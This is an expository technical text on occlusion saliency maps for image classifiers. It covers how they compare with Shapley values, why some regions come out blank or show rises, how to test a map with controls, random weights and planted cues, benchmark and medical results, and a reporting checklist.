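A region's occlusion drop equals the rise in score when that region is uncovered last. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes occlusion as an average that puts all its weight on this one contribution and so neglects interactions. Occlusion shares several properties with Shapley values, such as giving zero to a region that makes no difference in any combination. But a region with a drop of zero can still matter, as each face does when the other is hidden. Unlike Shapley values, occlusion values aren't guaranteed to add up to the total effect.

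An occlusion map and a map of Shapley values agree when the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per region, but Samek and colleagues point out that this equivalence does not hold for deep networks. The two maps can therefore differ without either being wrong.

The occlusion drop, the simpler measure, is worth keeping. Shapley values give 0.4 to each part in both examples, although covering one face changes nothing and covering the wheel changes the answer. The occlusion drop measures the effect of covering a part, which anyone can repeat with one forward pass.

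Occlusion also takes far less computing than exact Shapley values. For an image divided into 49 squares, occlusion needs 49 passes plus one for the original. Exact Shapley values need 2⁴⁹ passes, or about 563 trillion, which would take about 26,000 years at 676 passes per second. Practical programs sample the combinations instead, so their results can vary between runs. On average, half of the other regions are hidden when a region is revealed, so missingness bias is likely to be stronger than when occlusion hides a single patch.

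*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of model, some attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result applies to linear methods whose values add up to the total effect, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. Once a user has defined a concrete task, running the model repeatedly can work better. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion drops don't add up to the total effect, but this doesn't show that occlusion is reliable.

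A third measure, the "degree of responsibility", distinguishes the two examples and still gives the faces a nonzero value. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) use it in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A region's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of regions that includes it, changes the answer when covered, and has no unnecessary members. Each face gets 1/2, while the wheel and the window each get 1. With three interchangeable faces, each would get 1/3. The exact calculation is intractable for the pixels of a real image, so programs approximate it. The measure also does not reflect any fall in the score that leaves the answer unchanged.

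### How often one region can replace another

Redundancy is fairly common in photographs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet images into a 7 by 7 grid and covered most of the squares with zeros or a strong blur. They searched for minimal groups of visible squares that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. For 80% of the images, at most 10 squares, or about a fifth of the area, were enough.

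In their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found two or more such groups with no square in common in 18% of the images. They also give an average of 1.87 separate groups per image, which is inconsistent with their percentages, since those imply about 1.2. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of this kind on 5,000 images, in which about 30% had more than one group if two groups could share one square. The search can miss groups, and a grid of 32-pixel squares can't separate small features, so the true share of images with more than one group may be higher.

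An occlusion map is not always blank over two regions that are each sufficient alone for the classification, because showing a classifier more of an image can lower its score. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that a ResNet-50 classified as "ladybug" with the rest of the photograph masked. When a few more of the photograph's pixels were added (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the classification changed to a young newt. The model classified the whole photograph as "ladybug". A region that is sufficient alone may therefore not be sufficient alongside other parts of the image.

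### Finding the cause of a blank area

An area with drops near zero has at least five possible explanations. The table lists a test for each, starting with the tests that need the least computation.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated probability | Redraw the stored results as log-odds | A clear drop appears without new forward passes |
| Fill resembles the content | Compare the pixels before and after covering, then try a contrasting fill | The pixels hardly changed, and the new fill causes a drop |
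| Patch too small | Enlarge the patch until it hides the whole feature | A drop appears as the patch covers more of that feature |
| Redundancy | Cover a possible substitute elsewhere and test the area again | The area causes a drop only while the substitute is hidden |
| Irrelevance | Run all the tests above | No drop appears in any of them |

The log-odds test requires precise probabilities. If a web service rounds them to two decimals, 0.998 becomes 1.00 and the log-odds are infinite.

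A contrasting fill can change the classifier's score by itself. To test for this, the user can put the same fill on a nearby area of similar brightness that contains nothing of interest. If the score falls just as much there, the fill probably caused the original drop. Switching to SHAP doesn't solve the problem if the fill stays the same. Sarpong and Commey list as one of SHAP's axioms that an input equal to its replacement value gets an attribution of zero. With an inpainter, the user has to check that the object is gone from the filled image.

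*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the result depends strongly on how many features the program removes at once, because networks are nonlinear. In a photograph of a long fence, each section can stand in for the others, so a small patch has no effect. If two neighbouring faces are redundant, a patch large enough to cover both would produce a drop, and a user could mistake them for a single large feature. Covering each face with a separate patch, and leaving the space between them visible, avoids this confusion.

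If the user already suspects a substitute, the redundancy test requires one extra map. One patch stays on the first face while another slides over the rest of the image, and the second face now shows a drop of 0.8. Otherwise, the user can test all pairs of positions. A map with 169 positions has 14,196 pairs, which take 21 seconds at 676 passes per second. But testing pairs can't reveal three interchangeable faces, because one always remains visible.

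Covering everything except the blank area and checking whether the score stays high is the reverse test, and it works for any number of substitutes. One face alone would still score 0.9. Because the test hides most of the image, the fill may strongly affect the score. Repeating the test with pieces of background of the same size helps check for this, since they should score much lower than the face.

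A patch can also hide evidence for and against the class in equal amounts, which leaves the score unchanged. Smaller patches may then show a drop beside a rise. If none of these tests has any effect, the area is most likely irrelevant to the score, but this conclusion applies only to the patch sizes, fills and combinations tried.

### What a rise can mean

A rise can mean that the patch hid evidence for a competing class. Samek and colleagues show this with a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive, using layer-wise relevance propagation rather than occlusion. Both vehicles counted in favour of "passenger car" when they explained the raw score, but the locomotive counted against it when they explained the log-odds, because the locomotive also supports the class "locomotive". Covering the locomotive could therefore lower the logit for "passenger car" but raise its probability.

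A region can also lower the score without resembling a competing class. Kelly and Chockler's ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a washbasin a probability of 0.6 for the correct class, but this rose to 0.757 when some of the pixels were set to zero. Restoring pixels until 82% of the image was visible brought the probability back to 0.6, even though the network also classified the restored pixels on their own as a washbasin.

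Some rises have no settled explanation. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) describes covering parts of a face with skin colour, to avoid strong edges, and measuring a "happiness" score. In its example, which shows only one person, covering the mouth lowered the score considerably in both models tested, while covering the eyes sometimes raised it. The paper suggests that with the eyes covered, the models relied entirely on the mouth. The eyes may also have carried evidence against happiness.

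The fill can cause a rise if it looks like the target class. Black squares made Jain and colleagues' network more likely to predict "crossword puzzle", so a map for that class could show rises wherever the patch is placed.

Finally, the classifier may treat the absence of something as evidence for the target. Comparing the logits with and without the patch helps tell these causes apart. A change shared by all logits doesn't affect the probabilities, so the user should first subtract the average change over all classes.

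| Cause of the rise | Typical change in the logits | Effect of trying other fills |
|---|---|---|
| The patch hid evidence for a rival | The rival's logit falls | The rise remains |
| The target depends on the absence of what the patch hid | The target's logit rises | The rise remains |
| The fill resembles the target | The target's logit rises | The rise shrinks or disappears |

### Evidence that isn't in the image

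Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this dependence on something absent an "encoded absence" in *What is Missing?*. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, such as a certain kind of snout, if adding that concept to the image lowers the neuron's activity. A network can produce this with a negative weight from a unit that detects the snout, plus some other input that keeps the neuron active when there is no snout.

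One experiment tested whether real classifiers do this by pasting a 48-by-48-pixel fragment into a random corner of ImageNet images. For each channel or neuron in a network's last layer before the classifier, it used the 100 images that activated that unit most strongly. Some fragments were random, and others showed the patterns that activated the unit most or least.

| Fragment added | Mean activity, VGG-19 | Mean activity, ResNet-50 | Mean activity, vision transformer |
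|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating fragments reduced activity by 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50, while random ones reduced it by about 10%. The mere presence of a foreign fragment in the corner therefore explains little of the effect in these two networks. The difference was smaller in the vision transformer, where the least activating fragments reduced activity by 0.10 and random ones by 0.04.

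In the examples that Hesse and colleagues examined more closely, channels important for one class often responded to the absence of features from similar classes. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the photograph contains no spaniel's snout. An occlusion map may mark the setter's own snout and feet, but it can't show the effect of this absence, because there is no spaniel's snout to cover.

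Hesse and colleagues' remedy is to explain the score for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes. If a region in a photograph of a spaniel counts against "Irish setter", the absence of what it shows may support that class. They used Integrated Gradients, but the method should also work with occlusion, where such a region would appear as a rise. If the program stored the scores for all classes when it mapped the spaniel, it can make the "Irish setter" map without running the classifier again. The rise is still only a clue because, as they note, whatever fills the covered region may introduce a new concept.

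### What the model uses and where the object is

A drop on the background can correctly show that the model relies on the background. In a public collection of skin photographs, benign lesions often appear next to coloured stickers. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by training a network on images in which every benign case had an artificial sticker and no malignant case did. The network classified 100% of benign cases correctly with the sticker and 4% without it. For malignant cases, it was right 99% of the time without a sticker and never with one.

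An occlusion map that marked the sticker and left the lesion blank would correctly show what this network relies on, but it would fail a localisation test based on the lesion.

Maps for both classes are necessary in such a case. Hesse and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty for using the sticker as evidence for "benign". The retrained network classified 66% of benign cases without a sticker correctly, but only 17% of malignant cases with one. It still treated the sticker's absence as a sign of malignancy. Adding a second penalty, applied to the "malignant" score, raised accuracy on malignant cases with a sticker from 17% to 43%, still far below the 88% for malignant cases without one.

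Redundancy can hide this kind of dependence. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet-50 classified as "racket". Two regions containing part of the racket were each enough for that answer, with a confidence of about 0.23, and so was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A sliding patch over the shorts leaves the racket visible, so the map may be blank there even though the network associates shorts with rackets.

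Before attributing the result to the background, the user has to rule out an effect of the fill. A stronger check, suggested by the sticker experiment, is to add the suspected feature to many images, remove it from others, and count how often the classifier's prediction changes.

Even a drop on the object may reveal only part of what the classifier uses. Kelly and Chockler's ResNet-50 needed the area around the muzzle to identify a colobus monkey. With that area masked, it predicted "guenon", another kind of monkey. The rest of the photograph was therefore enough for the network to recognise a monkey, but not the right species. A map of the predicted labels would show this, whereas a map of the drop for "colobus" would only mark the muzzle.

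## Testing a map before relying on it

A single occlusion map gives a list of candidate regions, some of which may owe their drops to the settings. These tests help to separate them, starting with the ones that are easiest to run:

1. Repeat the map with other patch sizes, other fills and a shifted grid, and keep only the conclusions that survive.
2. Cover each surviving region as a whole.
3. Cover regions of equal area elsewhere in the image as a control.
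4. Make the same map for a copy of the network with random weights.
5. Plant a known cue in the images and check whether the map finds it.

The first three tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a model offered as a web service. Randomising the weights requires access to the model itself, and planting a cue usually requires retraining it.

### One photograph under six settings

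Suppose a classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.88 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The first map uses a 32-pixel patch filled with the mean colour and a stride of 8 pixels, and it marks the bird's head, a leaf and a bird feeder. The table gives invented values for the largest drop in probability in each region when one setting changes at a time.

| Setting | Head | Leaf | Feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
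| First map | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Patch of 16 pixels | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Patch of 64 pixels | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Black fill | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| White fill | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Grid moved 4 pixels right and down | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All six maps together take about 3,600 forward passes, or 5 seconds at 676 passes per second.

The drop at the head persists through every change, whereas the drop at the leaf becomes a slight rise when the fill is white. The classifier may still use the leaf, but these maps are no evidence that it does.

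The feeder needs more testing before anyone rules it out. A 16-pixel patch leaves most of the 30-pixel-wide feeder visible, so the drop of 0.01 is weak evidence against it. A 32-pixel patch can hide the whole feeder from only three starting positions in each direction. At a stride of 8, one grid can include such a position while the shifted grid misses it. A stride of 3 always includes one. If the drop of 0.16 returns at that stride, the feeder also passes the test.

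Deciding beforehand what counts as survival keeps the user from bending the rule to save a favourite region. A reasonable rule is that a region survives if covering it lowers the class score by at least 0.05 with every fill that hides it, at every patch size large enough to cover it.

### Covering the whole region, and regions elsewhere

A sliding patch often covers only part of an object, and half a head next to a gray square may lower the classifier's probability more than hiding the whole head would. Covering the whole region at once avoids this problem. Suppose the marked region around the head measures 48 by 40 pixels, or 3.8% of the image, and covering it with black lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.19. This drop confirms that the classifier's prediction depends on something in that region. If the probability had fallen only to 0.85, the much larger drops on the map would probably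 have come from the patch cutting the head in two.

Suppose that covering the head, which the map marks as important, with a black rectangle lowers the class score by 0.69. As a control, the user moves the same rectangle to, say, 99 random places away from the marked regions and records each drop. This shows how much of the 0.69 comes from covering any area of that size. If the control drops average 0.03 and reach at most 0.11, the head matters far more than its area explains. If they are around 0.60, most of the 0.69 comes from the classifier's sensitivity to black rectangles.

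The head's rank of first out of 100 is weak evidence and does not make the result significant at the 1% level. The head was chosen because the map showed large drops there, and some region always has the largest drop. The size of the gap between the head and the other regions is more informative, as is repeating the test on a few hundred photographs.

The control areas also have to fit the claim. Covering blurred background may have little effect on the classifier's output, so some control areas should have as much contrast as the bird's head. To claim that the classifier uses the head in particular, rather than any part of the bird, the user should also cover areas of the same size on the wing and breast.

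### Random weights and planted cues

If a network with random weights produces a map that looks like the trained network's map, the pattern probably comes from the image and the patch rather than from anything learned about goldfinches. For instance, a gray patch changes the pixels more over a bright bird than over a gray road, and that difference may affect even an untrained network's output.

One check compares the trained network's map with a map from an untrained copy of the network. The comparison should use logits, because an untrained network often gives all 1,000 classes probabilities near 0.001, which occlusion can barely lower. Giving each map its own colour scale can make tiny fluctuations look like a strong pattern. A rank correlation avoids both problems of scale. A correlation of 0.06 would show that the trained network's map depends on what the network learned, while 0.6 would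 be a reason to distrust that map. Sarpong and Commey ask every study to report at least one check of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Passing the check shows only that training affects the map, not that the map marks the right regions.

Planting a cue comes closer to a test with a known answer. The user retrains a copy of the network on photographs in which every goldfinch has a small blue mark, 12 pixels wide, in a random place. A red mark of the same size appears equally often in all classes, so it carries no information about the class. The user then removes the blue mark from test photographs and keeps those in which the network's prediction changes, because the change shows that the network relied on the mark.

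Suppose each of 200 test photographs contains a blue mark that the classifier uses and a red decoy that it doesn't. The highest cell of the map covers the blue mark in 187 photographs and the red one in 9. A randomly placed 32-pixel patch would touch a given mark in about 10 of the 200 (5%), so the map locates the cue and highlights the decoy no more often than chance. If the highest cell missed the blue mark in most photographs, a blank area in a map made with the same settings would not be reliable evidence that the classifier doesn't use that area.

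Passing a test with a planted cue shows only that the map can locate similar cues. Sarpong and Commey note that the planted task has to match the question the user wants to answer. If a map locates a small, bright mark, that is little evidence that it would locate pneumonia. A large, faint shadow would be a better cue for that test.

Sarpong and Commey also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that these methods create. A dishonest vendor could presumably train a classifier to recognise gray squares in the same way, though realistic fills make this harder.

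### The benchmark record

In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen tested maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. They used a separate ResNet-50 for each set and included only images it classified correctly. The patch was 29 pixels wide and the stride was 3. They used 1,000 other images to choose the cut-off for drawing boxes. Lower values are better in every column.

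| Map | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% (box around the whole image) | 0.2083 (random map) | 0.2151 (random map) |
| Gray patch | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 |
| Inpainted patch | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 |
| LIME, gray fill | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 |

Boxes drawn from gray-patch maps did worse than a box around the whole image, by 44 photographs out of 2,000. Maps made with inpainting did about as well as the whole-image box. Whether they did better depends on which baseline figure is right, because the table gives 39.7% and its caption gives 38.56%. The caption's figure may come from a different set of photographs, since 38.56% of 2,000 is not a whole number. With either figure, the inpainting maps are within one percentage point of the baseline.

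On deletion, gray-patch maps were 4% better than random maps on ImageNet and 19% worse on Places365. Inpainted maps beat random ones on both.

LIME did better than the sliding patch in every column, although it used 1,000 altered images per map and the sliding patch used 4,356. LIME hides many regions at once, so it can detect redundant evidence that is missed when only one patch is covered. Its regions also follow the colours and edges in the image, so boxes drawn around them tend to fit objects well, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier uses.

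These are poor results for the sliding patch, but they come from one patch size. The patch-size study by Bansal and colleagues found that patch size alone can determine whether a map passes the localisation test, so the 41.9% error should not be generalised to all occlusion maps.

### What the measures leave out

The localisation test penalises a map that correctly marks the background, and it can also fail a correct map of the object. If a classifier recognises a dog by its head, and the head fills a quarter of the box around the dog, a perfect box around the head overlaps the dog's box by only 0.25. The test is much better suited to finding objects than to finding out what a classifier depends on.

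*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) argues that a map can highlight plausible anatomy for reasons unrelated to the prediction, so it uses occlusion as the reference for testing other heatmaps. It covers each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's mean colour, ranks the cells by the change in the class score, and compares this ranking with another heatmap's. One method agreed with radiologists' boxes more often when the test allowed a loose overlap, but less with the classifier's own occlusion map, on all three networks tested. The comparison separates agreement with radiologists from agreement with the model, but it cannot validate occlusion itself, and any effect of the mean-colour fill carries over into the reference.

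Deletion scores also depend on the fill, and the later part of the curve comes from mostly blank images, where missingness bias is strong. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a network's poor performance on such unnatural images can make a map appear faithful. Hooker and colleagues blank the same pixels in the training images and retrain the network, so blanked images are no longer new to it. But this tests the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

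The shape of the blanked area also affects the result. A random pixel-by-pixel map scatters blank pixels everywhere and destroys fine texture across the whole image, while an occlusion map removes compact areas and leaves the rest intact. This may be one reason gray-patch maps scored worse than random ones on Places365. Scenes also contain a lot of redundant evidence, which covering one patch at a time can miss. A fairer baseline is the same map rotated 180 degrees, which blanks areas of the same shape and size in the wrong places. The user can also repeat the test with a second fill and compare only the part of the curve where less than a fifth of the image is blank.

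Faithfulness Correlation, another common score, measures whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the classifier's output more when those sets have higher values on the map. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 networks and found the score indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated. Nishankar and colleagues also found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. They hid 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Such small, scattered changes may barely affect the classifier.

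### Results on newer networks

Occlusion had mixed results in Nishankar and colleagues' peak-in-box test on 1,000 photographs. They also measured stability as the largest change in the map when the image changes very slightly, so lower values mean a steadier map.

| Network | Peak in box, occlusion | Peak in box, Grad-CAM | Instability, occlusion | Instability, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 98% | 0.94 | 0.27 |
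| Swin-B | 78% | 100% | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 78% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 66% | 100% | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 92% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.21 |

ResNet-50 is convolutional, MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention, and the other three are transformers. A random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time, so 66% on MaxViT-S is only slightly better than chance, while 95% on ResNet-50 is a good result.

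Occlusion was steadier than Grad-CAM on the other three networks, scoring 1.00 against 1.94 on the standard vision transformer, 0.71 against 1.19 on one size of EfficientViT, and 0.95 against 1.70 on the other. RISE was steadier than occlusion on all eight networks.

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a strong rise over the background in an occlusion map counted as a peak in the wrong place. They also scored some methods by the share of the heatmap that falls inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM on Swin-B scored 100% in the box test but only 51% on this stricter measure, so a perfect box score is weak evidence about the rest of the map. They did not calculate the stricter score for occlusion.

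A method's good result on one network only weakly predicts its result on another. Rankings of methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was 0.17. Testing both occlusion and Grad-CAM on the network in question is therefore a safer way to choose between them.

### Results in medicine

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heatmap methods, including occlusion, with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how well people agree. The classifiers were ensembles of 30 networks. In the July 2022 version of the paper, all seven methods located the findings significantly worse than the second group. Grad-CAM generally did best. The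 study tested occlusion on only one type of network, DenseNet-121.

The detailed figures are for Grad-CAM, the leading method, not occlusion. On average, its overlap with the outlines was 27% lower than the radiologists'. It was 76% lower for lung lesions but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The classifier detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, but the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

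Saporta and colleagues point out that such a failure may occur because the classifier uses the wrong evidence, because the heatmap method misrepresents a good classifier, or both. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell which. Planting a cue can help because the user then knows what the classifier relies on.

Scores also need to be compared with chance. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) makes occlusion maps of mammograms by blurring a 12.5 mm wide window in steps of 6 mm and recording the drop in the logit. A map scores a hit if its peak lies within 5 mm of the lesion. For a round lesion 10 mm across in a breast image of 150 square centimetres, a random peak would score a hit about 2% of the time, compared with 61% in the photograph test above. The paper also compares the average map value per pixel inside and outside the lesion, a measure that doesn't improve just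 because the lesion is large.

The stroke study by Herzog and colleagues is one of the better results for occlusion. A network given only brain scans predicted poor recovery partly from the frontal lobes, according to both the occlusion and Grad-CAM maps. Changes in these regions are associated with age, which strongly predicts recovery. When the researchers gave the model each patient's age and other clinical data directly, the frontal regions disappeared from the average maps, as one would expect if the network had been using the scans to estimate age.

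Alternatively, the maps may have faded because the model hardly needed the scans once it had the clinical data. A model using only the clinical data ranked a patient with a poor outcome above one with a good outcome 80.9% of the time, and adding the scans raised this only to 81.2%. Herzog and colleagues did check that the scan-only network had learned something (71.4%, against 49.8% for a model without patient data), but this check tested the network's predictions rather than the maps.

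In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025), occlusion maps were concentrated for patients from the North American cohort ADNI and more diffuse for patients from a Latin American cohort, where the classifier also performed worse. This difference is consistent with the drop in performance, but the maps come from selected patients. The ADNI maps also covered three diagnostic classes, while the Latin American maps covered only two, so part of the difference may come from the task.

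Badawi and colleagues could not check their mammogram maps against expert outlines because not all the datasets included them. Instead, they measured how concentrated and consistent the maps were, but a map can be both and still mark the wrong place.

### Do the maps help people?

Innani and colleagues distinguish whether covering a region changes the prediction from whether an expert finds the region medically meaningful. Studies with doctors often combine these questions. A map that marks the edge of a microscope slide may correctly show what affects the model's prediction but be useless for a diagnosis. Experts who reject such a map may be objecting to the evidence the classifier used rather than to the map's accuracy.

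There is little direct evidence on occlusion maps. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* examined how well they agreed with radiologists in lung cancer screening, using 20 images from 20 patients. With so few cases, an observed agreement of 70% would be compatible with a true rate between 46% and 88%.

Heatmaps in general have not always impressed doctors. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed five heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. None agreed that the maps were specific, and some distrusted the colour scale or the highlighted regions. Most gave neutral answers on the level of detail and their overall satisfaction.

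Heatmaps can also be compared with eye-tracking recordings of where people look. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-rays and for photographs of birds and faces. They found that a heatmap could score almost perfectly on one measure of similarity and near zero on another, though they did not test occlusion. Even close agreement would not show that the classifier uses what people look at.

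None of this evidence shows whether doctors make better decisions with an occlusion map than without one. A study testing this would have to include cases where the classifier is wrong, because a convincing map could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use heatmaps like these, covering the model, the settings and the evidence. They intend it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard. The table adapts the checklist to occlusion, with the goldfinch map as an example.

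| What to report | Goldfinch map |
|---|---|
| Model, input size and target score | Network name and version; 224 × 224 pixels; probability of "goldfinch", 0.88 on the original |
| Patch size, stride and borders | 32 and 8 pixels; 25 × 25 positions; no clipped patches |
| Fill | ImageNet mean colour, applied before normalisation |
| Display | Drop at each patch centre; linear interpolation; rises kept; colours from −0.5 to 0.5 |
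| Random elements | None; for noise or an inpainter, the seed and number of samples |
| Other settings tried | Patches of 16 and 64 pixels, black and white fills, shifted grid; all maps published |
| Check with random weights | Rank correlation of 0.06 with the original map |
| Faithfulness | Drop of 0.69 for the head, against an average of 0.03 for 99 control areas |
| Stability | Largest change in any cell after adding faint noise: 0.04 |
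| Known weaknesses | Leaf undecided; one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence; drops do not add up to the total effect |
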